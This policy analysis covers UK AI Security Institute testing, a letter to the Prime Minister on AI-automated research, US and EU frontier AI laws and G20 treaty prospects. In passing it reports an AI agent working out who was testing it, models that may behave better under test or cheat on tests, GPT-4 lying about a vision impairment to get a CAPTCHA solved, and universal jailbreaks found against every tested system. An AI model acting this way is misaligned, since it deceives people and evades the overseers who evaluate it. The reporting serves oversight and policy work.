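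In April an AI agent confined to a sealed-off part of AISI's research platform worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff, despite precautions. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave better than usual during the tests. AISI's results are probably the best that any government has, but they are estimates with errors in both directions.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

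AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, drew on these tests in their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which the government published on 30 November. They also used data that OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research groups had shared with them.

Their main subject was the use of AI to build more AI. AI already plays a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research work, Inc. Russia reported in its summary. At customer prices, OpenAI researchers' use of agents in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their research tasks that take several hours without human help, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, estimated from internal company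 data that this use of AI had roughly doubled the speed at which models were improving.

The directors were unsure whether AI could ever build its successors without any human involvement. "How far this goes is highly uncertain," Burnham read out to MPs, according to the Press Association's report in Nation.Cymru. The directors thought AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, but they called this a conjecture and said they did not know when it would happen or how large the effect would be.

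They argued that partial automation is dangerous too. About 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor, far more than its staff could watch. When agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, a company has to use other AI systems to do the checking. If one of those systems overlooks a flaw in the training of the next model, and that model helps to write and check its successor, the flaw may spread before any person sees it. This could happen without superintelligence or an AI system that tries to escape.

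The directors wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported. No known method fully ensures that a model always acts as its developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*. The directors described a lack of evidence and did not predict that the techniques will fail. Their statement is still serious coming from a government's own scientists, because developers need that evidence before they build such systems, and they are building them anyway.

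The letter's weakest point is the source of its numbers. AISI can run its own tests on a model, but it cannot independently count what agents did inside OpenAI in a given week. A company may want to exaggerate the figure to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation, and AISI cannot tell which. The directors also pointed out that developers decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and that outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits.

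The directors proposed the modest remedy of draft voluntary standards, which AISI would publish in the coming weeks. These would cover how companies monitor advanced models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risk. Officials cannot announce a law that ministers have not agreed to, so the choice of voluntary standards may reflect government policy more than the directors' view of what is needed.

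### A Cabinet committee and £500 million

Burnham responded to the letter by setting up an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. According to 10 Downing Street, its two jobs are to "unlock the opportunities of AI" and to manage AI safely. A Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions on behalf of the whole Cabinet. This could matter a good deal, because in October ministers were still struggling to agree on what any new rules should cover, and a Prime Minister can settle the argument as chair. But the committee has no powers over AI companies, and its two jobs will sometimes conflict. For example, a rule that slows down a developer in London makes AI safer but the British industry less competitive, at least in the short run.

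The 2026 Budget provided £500 million on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The new money covers frontier AI testing, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Downing Street did not say how the money would be split, or over how many years it would be spent.

The whole sum would fund AISI at its present size for about eight years, so most of the money will go on protecting public services from attack unless ministers plan to enlarge the institute enormously. That spending is sensible after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but it would do very little to prevent a developer from losing control of a model.

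### What goodwill has achieved

Companies have given AISI access that it might not have obtained through a law, since an inspector with legal powers but no cooperation might not have known what to ask for. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. By July 2026, AISI was also attacking the systems that frontier companies use to monitor AI inside their own laboratories, to find weak points.

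It is harder to show that the public is safer as a result. AISI's red team looks for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. DSIT reported in December 2025 that the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold improvement. AISI had worked with the companies on their defences, so it probably deserves part of the credit. But it found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and protection varied widely, depending mostly on how much effort the company had made, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Two months later AISI published an automated method that produced such jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

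The basic problem with a voluntary system is that a company that makes little effort to test its models is also the least likely to invite AISI to examine them. A friendly relationship with Anthropic or Google DeepMind does not solve this. In September Onwurah asked the government how confident it was that developers were testing their models thoroughly enough before release. Ministers can answer that for the models AISI has examined, but they have much less information about the rest.

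Even the more careful companies can lose ground to rivals when they slow down. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay starting to train its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The waiting period directly addresses the danger that AISI described, but it is an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time, and a rival that made no such promise could use the two weeks to catch up. OpenAI said its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. It has called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer over safety do not lose business to those that hurry.

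### What legal powers would add

Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of Datactic, told ITPro that AI developers were unlikely to open themselves to inspection voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. ControlAI has proposed a much stronger measure, a regulator that would license developers whose models use more than certain amounts of compute. Licences would come in three tiers and cover a model before, during and after its development. The regulator could also prohibit models from having particular abilities, such as copying themselves without permission or improving themselves autonomously.

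Several powers fall between these two proposals, and the case for each is different. A right of access would let AISI choose which models to examine, including those a company uses only internally, and check figures like the ones in the letter. If the law required developers to report serious incidents, the government would no longer depend on a company's honesty, or on a victim such as Hugging Face noticing the damage. Both powers would apply equally to careful and careless companies, which is what OpenAI says it wants.

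Engineers now discuss faults with the AI Security Institute (AISI) at an early stage. If those conversations could lead to a fine, their employers' lawyers might stop them. The government could reduce this risk by keeping AISI as the tester and giving enforcement to another body, perhaps the single regulator that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants. Britain already does this in aviation, where one organisation investigates accidents to learn from them and another enforces the safety rules.

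A foreign developer might also respond to a new law by keeping its models out of Britain, and AISI would then see less than it does today. But AISI's warning to the Prime Minister relied heavily on numbers that companies chose to share, so a right to check those numbers seems worth that risk.

A power to block a release is harder to defend at present. A company that lost months of sales would go to court, and AISI would have to justify its decision with tests that models are known to cheat on. Blocking one company's model also might not keep its dangerous capabilities out of circulation for long. AISI found this summer that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyberattack as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If a British regulator stopped a dangerous closed model, a developer abroad might publish an equally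 capable open-weight model within about half a year, and anyone in Britain could download it.

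## How lawmakers in the United States and the European Union define what to restrict

Any law that goes further than voluntary testing has to specify which models it covers. That definition determines which developers the law binds, and whether they must act before they train a model, before they sell it or only after it has done harm. American and European lawmakers have mostly defined the models by either the amount of compute used to train them or the abilities of the finished system. Some also consider the size of the company.

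### The Sanders–Casar bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with any of six "precursor" traits. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

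Sanders and Casar's bill would count a system as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognitive performance "across most domains", or if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. This wording comes from the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The British draft has only a version of the second test, defining superintelligence by what a system could do to the state.

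The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had described a much broader ban three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, included systems that "match or exceed" people across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A chatbot that translates, writes code and drafts contracts about as well as an ordinary professional arguably meets that description already. The later wording sets a higher bar, but neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with the average adult or the best specialist in each field.

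The bill defines a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first on its list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the ability to hack, to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits, including systems that a company uses only internally.

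The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would end once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued its rules. Developers would then submit a plan before starting work on an advanced model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

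The length of the pause would therefore depend on how quickly the government could build a department. Congress last created one in 2002, when it formed Homeland Security largely by merging existing agencies. The AI department would have far less to start from. A president who disliked AI regulation could accidentally prolong the pause by being slow to appoint the department's leaders, or end it early by approving weak rules.

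An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", losing its charter and dissolving permanently (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The British draft sets a higher maximum sentence for individuals, life imprisonment, but its fines would leave most large companies in business.

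The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and to work with allies and use export controls to stop others from building it. The new department would share this task with the State Department. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause before such an agreement exists. ControlAI's draft faces the same objection in Britain, where a pause would bind few of the leading developers. Most of them would be bound by an American pause.

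### Would the bill ban today's AI?

Del Schlangen argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill would outlaw models that frontier companies already have. He relied mainly on a press release in which the sponsors state that AI models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are precursor traits. A model that automates research would meet the definition however much time it saved, though whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research is debatable.

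Schlangen also pointed out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it. The British draft at least distinguishes AI that chooses its own research methods from AI whose plans a person has approved. The trait in the American bill depends on what the system can do, so a company could not make a model legal by supervising it more closely.

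Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. In the press release, he said it would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. The bill's coverage of some current systems therefore seems deliberate. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company might be able to repair a model instead of destroying it.

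This is a reasonable defence of restricting the newest research models, but it does not justify the ban on possession. Some models that anyone can download are already good at hacking. On a plain reading of the ban, a student with one of them on a university server would possess a prohibited system. The sponsors could fix this by applying the precursor ban only to developers, or only above a certain amount of compute.

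Some people in the industry support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

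### Narrower bills in Congress

Other members of Congress have proposed less drastic laws that would apply under different conditions. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would base its requirements for audits and risk assessments on a company's revenue and resources. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

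The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down an AI system capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Sobel's British amendment would have made ministers wait until someone had compromised a protected computer system. Under the American bill, officials could therefore stop an attack before it began, but they would need good evidence of what the system could do.

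S. 2938, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times that in the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers of models above this threshold would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary could propose a different definition of the models covered, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial guide to bills. The programme would also draw up options, including nationalisation, for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, according to the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki.

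### What the midterm elections changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, Democrats will chair the committees, decide which bills get hearings and be able to summon company executives to testify. The two Sanders–Casar bills are still in committee and will lapse when the present Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

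The Democrats can pass a bill in the House by themselves, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. An AI bill supported by every Democratic senator would still need four Republican votes. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and favours stronger AI regulation, thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes because several Republicans, including Hawley, already want to act.

President Trump could still veto the result. He told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if all members voted, so the Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that Congress would reach those numbers for rules strong enough to slow AI development unless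 something at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack happened first.

The Democrats also disagree about what a bill should do. Casar said in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement could be a priority and might attract Republicans. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models and to submit that use to audits. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would override state AI laws only where they are less strict, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

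Voters did not clearly ask for a ban on superintelligence either. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Landes reports that about 33 local measures restricting data centres passed, but the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. People who supported the measures for those reasons may have no opinion about superintelligence.

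A federal ban therefore looks unlikely before Trump leaves office. Congress could more easily require incident reports or protect whistleblowers, and it could add such measures to the annual defence or spending bills, which a president is reluctant to veto. It can also hold hearings without the president's signature. Wiblin suggests asking companies under oath which models they are training and how much compute they are using. The answers would help lawmakers decide where to set a trigger.

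### The European Union's rules for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could spread widely through the EU because of a model's abilities or reach. A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not ban superintelligence or mention it by name.

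A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are equivalent. It can change the threshold without a new Act, unless the European Parliament or member governments object. These powers let the Commission respond as the connection between compute and danger changes.

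Developers of all general-purpose models have some basic duties, such as keeping technical documents and publishing a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the systemic-risk line must also test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce the models' systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These risks are close to the list of dangerous skills in the British draft.

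These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on sale before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

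The Commission can therefore require the access that AISI has to request. Google DeepMind's London staff already work under these rules in practice, because Google sells Gemini in the EU. A British law with similar duties would cost the company less than a new system would, because the company could reuse much of its testing and paperwork.

The Act's main gap is that its duties cover only models placed on the European market. It would probably not apply to a company in San Francisco that used a model only for its own research. That is a serious omission, given how much companies now use their most powerful models in-house.

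### State laws in America

California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills that gap. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

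New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has adopted the same general approach and added outside audits. The three states' laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, which is useful if someone with the power to act reads the disclosures. None of the laws bans superintelligence or requires a licence to train a model.

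The revenue test spares small firms from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a firm's work is. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors and train an enormous model, yet escape the heavier duties in California and New York because it sold nothing. It would still be doing the work that worries supporters of a ban.

### One model under each law

The table shows how each law or bill would treat a large company that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations today and sold it in Europe and America. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about this scale, although OpenAI has not published the figure.

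| Law or bill | Trigger | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill, not passed | More than 10^25 operations for the pause; superintelligence or one precursor trait for the ban | Stop development until the rules exist, then submit a plan and seek approval for release |
| EU AI Act, in force | Capabilities equal to the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, then test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report incidents |
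| California and New York laws | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing for this model |
| Hawley's bill, not passed | More than 10^26 operations | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, not passed | The company's revenue and resources | Undergo audits and assessments suited to its size |
| ControlAI's British draft, not passed | Improvement in a precursor skill, or work on automated AI research | Follow the safety rules, and avoid any prohibited work in Britain |

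The EU would let this developer argue that the special duties should not apply to its model. GPT-4 was among the best models in the world in 2023, but newer ones are far better, so the developer could fairly say that its model no longer matches the most advanced.

The Sanders–Casar bill is much stricter. In a test described in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model told a worker that it had a vision impairment to get him to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. Deception is one of the bill's precursor traits. A court might decide that the bill requires something more serious than one lie in a test. Otherwise, the bill would permanently ban GPT-4, even though the model was already out of date.

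### Compute or capability?

Compute is easy to use as a trigger because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For the usual type of language model, the number of operations is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in the training data. Each value takes about six operations per token. A model with 300 billion such values, trained on 11 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.1 × 10^13) operations, or about 2 × 10^25.

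The developer would therefore know in advance that it would cross the EU's line, and an inspector could check the developer's claim against the number of chips and how long they ran. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 10,000 chips would take about 58 days, which would be hard to pass off as a short experiment.

The same amount of compute produces a better model every year. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, which is close to published estimates for language models. A developer that needed 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model in 2023 would need less than 7 × 10^24 to match it a year later, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. By 2026 it would need about 7 × 10^23. A developer that stayed just under the threshold in 2026 could build a model that would have taken about 27 times as much compute in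 2023.

The threshold therefore covers old models that are no longer a concern and misses new ones that might be. Lowering it every year would cover more of those new models, but also many more harmless ones. Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model, which affected the results in AISI's tests.

A trigger based on capability would not have these problems. A model that can hack into a power station is dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train it. But someone has to test for the ability, and a full test is possible only once the model exists, when a company may already have a system that the law forbids it to possess. Tests can also produce wrong results, as AISI has found.

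The EU's combination of compute and abilities is the most sensible of these designs. It uses compute to identify in advance the few developers who must notify the authorities and test their models, and then uses the models' abilities to determine whether the special duties still make sense. For a ban, lawmakers could also use compute to decide whom to inspect, and reserve prison sentences for developers who knowingly continued after tests had found a prohibited ability. Smaller models would still need occasional checks, since a new method could make one dangerous even if it were far below the compute threshold.

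## How Britain could bring about an international agreement

American and European laws on frontier AI apply only to developers that operate or sell there. To cover other developers, governments would need an international agreement, and in Britain only ministers can negotiate one.

### Who makes a treaty

Ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch and that ministers now use without a vote in Parliament. Signing a treaty usually shows that a country intends to join it, and ratifying it creates the legal commitment. MPs and peers cannot open talks, choose the negotiators or amend the text. ControlAI's draft bill would change this a little by creating a duty to seek an agreement.

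Parliament's formal role comes between signature and ratification. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, a minister must lay the treaty before Parliament and wait 21 sitting days. A day counts only if both Houses sit, so the wait is a little over five weeks if they sit four days a week. If neither House votes against the treaty in that time, the government can ratify it.

If the Commons votes against ratifying a treaty, the minister can lay a statement explaining why Britain should ratify it anyway. MPs then have another 21 sitting days in which they can vote against it again. They can do this any number of times, so a majority could hold up a treaty indefinitely. The Lords cannot, because a minister can override their objection by giving reasons. In January 2024 peers voted to delay a treaty on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda, and ministers ratified it three months later.

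In the Act's first 15 years, the Commons never used its power to delay a treaty. The government's majority usually protects it from such a vote, and in exceptional cases a minister can skip the procedure. The power would also be of little use to supporters of a ban, who want Britain to join a treaty, because MPs cannot use it to make ministers negotiate one.

A treaty does not change the law inside Britain until Parliament passes an Act. An agreement that required Britain to forbid certain research, inspect data centres or imprison offenders would need one. Governments normally get the Act passed before they ratify, so that Britain can comply as soon as the treaty binds it. Britain signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but ratified it only in May 1996, a month after Parliament had created the necessary offences and powers of inspection. Ministers can move faster when they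 want to. They signed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in December 1997, and by the end of July 1998 Parliament had passed the Act and Britain had ratified the treaty.

If Parliament had already passed a corrected version of ControlAI's bill, ministers could ratify a matching treaty within weeks, which is a modest practical reason to legislate early.

These rules do not cover declarations and compacts that carry political weight but are not binding in international law, so ministers do not have to lay them before Parliament. The Manchester Compact will probably be non-binding, in which case MPs would have no statutory chance to object to it.

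### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits since 2023 have all produced non-binding agreements. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, and meet again. The declaration did not require any government to restrict a developer. Its main achievement was that the United States and China signed the same description of the danger.

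At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, agreed to work out at what point a model's risks would become severe. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own limits on risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. No other summit has come so close to restricting development, but each company sets its own limits and judges whether its models exceed them.

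Britain and the United States refused to sign the next declaration, at Paris in February 2025. About 60 other governments and organisations signed, including China and India. Twycross (2025), a minister in the Lords, gave Britain's reasons in a letter to the Conservative peer Lord Effingham that July. She wrote that Britain had agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the same summit. But she said the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Those criticisms were fair, because the text was mostly about access to AI, jobs and the environment.

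In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, endorsed a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation. That week Lord Hunt wrote in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that nations were competing "desperately" for the AI companies' investment when they should have been discussing a prohibition. The summits have gained signatories since Seoul, but their declarations have dealt less and less with the danger that brought governments to Bletchley. Burnham is now trying to return to that subject with a different group of countries.

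### What Burnham told MPs

On 30 November, Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham how he would deal with AI systems that were advancing faster than people could make them safe. In the transcript Byrne published that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham responded by asking MPs to treat the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". Burnham read from AISI's letter and then set out four principles for an international agreement, covering control, transparency, independent checks and public benefit.

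Burnham wants the G20 to adopt them as the Manchester Compact at its leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Before the previous summit, in Miami this December, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. These are probably the draft voluntary standards that its directors promised in their letter. 10 Downing Street announced that Burnham had also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This could matter a good deal to G20 members that have no such institute and would otherwise have to rely on what developers tell them.

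The table compares the four principles with the prohibition that MPs and peers have requested. The right-hand column combines their requests with the ControlAI draft.

| Subject | Burnham's principles | The prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Nobody develops superintelligence, or at least not until people know how to control it |
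| Transparency | Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly | Data centres record who uses their computing power and report it to the government |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Inspectors with legal powers look for forbidden work |
| Public benefit | Developers build AI for science and medicine, and keep it from bad actors | Specialised AI for science and medicine continues |
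| Legal force | A political agreement, with each country applying it at home | A treaty, and a criminal law in Britain |

The two columns are fairly close on public benefit, and they overlap on transparency and checks. They differ most on control, because Burnham's first principle describes how an AI system should behave once it is built, whereas a prohibition would prevent some systems from being built.

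However, the principle could lead to much the same result if read strictly. If developers had to show in advance that people could correct and stop a system, nobody could lawfully build a superintelligence until they had the evidence that AISI's directors found lacking. That is roughly the moratorium Hunt proposed in January. Associated Press reported that Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, which, taken literally, would cover the research as well as the finished product.

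The compact would have this effect only if it specified who judges the evidence and when, and what happens if the evidence is not good enough. Burnham's principles do not cover any of these points. Experts could check a developer's work, but he did not say that the developer would have to stop if the result was bad.

He had a fuller list to draw on in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which was published twelve days before the hearing and identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. According to the report, Britain lacks, among other things, statutory powers to get access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, controls on the models companies use internally, and a "power to stop". Byrne wrote that Burnham had picked up many of the report's principles. That is true of reporting and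 verification, but Burnham left out the legal powers that would make companies comply.

Even the wording of the first principle is unsettled, and diplomats can spend months on a difference as large as the one between its two versions. In the version that LBC reported, users should be able to tell an AI system when it has gone wrong, which a feedback button on a chatbot would allow. In Downing Street's version, people should be able to recognise when a system is going wrong and step in. That is far more demanding, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for the most advanced models.

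Haste may explain some of this. Burnham and his staff were still working on the principles over the weekend before the hearing, according to Politico's reporting, which enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* summarised in early December. Lord Clement-Jones said that week that the principles needed much more work. If Britain applied the test of practical clarity that Twycross applied to the Paris declaration, it could not sign its own compact as it stands. AISI's standards will have to supply most of the detail.

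### Agreement abroad before law at home

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further. He acknowledged that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which lets ministers add requirements later, does not fully deal with AI. The government has no timetable for a separate bill. In 2025, before Burnham became prime minister, Twycross had already written that AI legislation "must fit within a broader global approach", while also promising to bring such legislation forward.

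Britain has sensible reasons to seek an international agreement before it drafts its own law. A developer that works in several countries would face one set of rules, and Britain would avoid having to rewrite its law a year later to match the agreement. But an agreement without legal force depends entirely on what each country does at home. If every government waits for the others before it drafts a law, the leaders could sign an agreement in Manchester that none of them can carry out.

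Burnham could largely avoid this by preparing a bill during the talks. It is already fairly clear that its requirements for transparency, incident reporting and outside checks would survive almost any negotiation, since they are among the things he wants everyone else to accept.

### How the G20 works

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so it covers most of the states that matter for frontier AI. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or power to make law. A different member holds the presidency each year, chairs the meetings and proposes the agenda. Senior officials known as sherpas negotiate a legally non-binding text for the leaders to adopt by consensus.

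The host of a G20 summit can get a declaration adopted over a member's objections, as South Africa showed in Johannesburg in November 2025, even though consensus should give every member a veto. The United States boycotted the summit and objected to the declaration, and Argentina left the negotiations just before the end. *India's message clear, trade should be trusted* (Mohan, 2025) reported that the other leaders adopted the text anyway. The White House complained that South Africa had acted despite "consistent and robust US objections". According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the declaration called for AI that was "human-centered" and "development-oriented".

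Burnham could do the same in Manchester if the United States refused to sign, but his compact would then leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based. An agreement on how companies control their most powerful models loses most of its purpose without the United States, whereas a declaration about development can still do some good.

The G20 has also adopted AI principles before. At Osaka in 2019 its leaders, including those of the United States, China and Russia, welcomed a list drawn from the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. It covered transparency, safety, accountability and respect for human values. Governments have often cited the list since, but it did not stop the race that Hunt described. Burnham's four principles overlap heavily with the list, so agreeing on them alone would add very little.

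### The lesson of 2008

In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September, Burnham cited a more encouraging precedent, the G20's response to the financial crisis of 2008. He recalled that the G20 had formed small working groups to agree principles that each country then put into practice, and said the method "worked", according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He promised to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for AI, as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

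The method partly worked. In April 2009 the G20 leaders met in London under Gordon Brown and created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors whether members carry out financial reforms. The next year they endorsed Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Members wrote Basel III into their own laws even though it was not a treaty, and banks now hold considerably more capital as a result.

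A committee of central bankers and supervisors in Basel, not the G20 itself, wrote those rules, and it had been producing such standards for decades. Every G20 member already had a regulator with legal power over its banks, and the crisis had just shown how much damage weak rules could do. AI has nothing comparable yet. AISI and its counterparts are a few years old and still find serious faults in their own tests, and most governments, including Britain's, have no regulator with authority over how a company develops a frontier model. The attack on Hugging Face alarmed politicians, but it did not put millions of people out of work as the financial crisis did.

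The G20 has also helped start a treaty. In 2013 its leaders backed an OECD plan against tax avoidance by multinational companies. Officials turned part of the plan into a binding convention outside the G20, and more than 60 governments signed it in 2017. Four years was quick for a treaty of that size, but it would be slow for superintelligence if Lord Leong's experts are right that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030.

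These cases suggest that a useful Manchester Compact would need the leaders to endorse a named set of technical standards, set a date by which each country must put them into law, and ask a permanent body to report publicly on which countries had done so. The leaders could also open negotiations on a treaty elsewhere. Only those negotiations could lead to the prohibition that MPs and peers want, and Burnham has not proposed them.

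### A year to agree

Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree safeguards, and The Straits Times reported that he acknowledged the world could not wait for the summit. The G20 calendar does not suit this urgency. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that sherpas tend to settle the outline of a summit's agreement at their first meetings, in December or January and then in March. He expected only something very general from Miami, such as a speech.

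Officials expect the war in Ukraine to dominate the Miami summit and do not expect a separate session on AI. British diplomats plan to promote the four principles in private. AISI therefore has until about March to influence the talks with its standards. That is enough time to circulate a draft but not to finish the standards. Andrew Strait, a senior official at AISI until August, told Politico that fully developed standards would take years.

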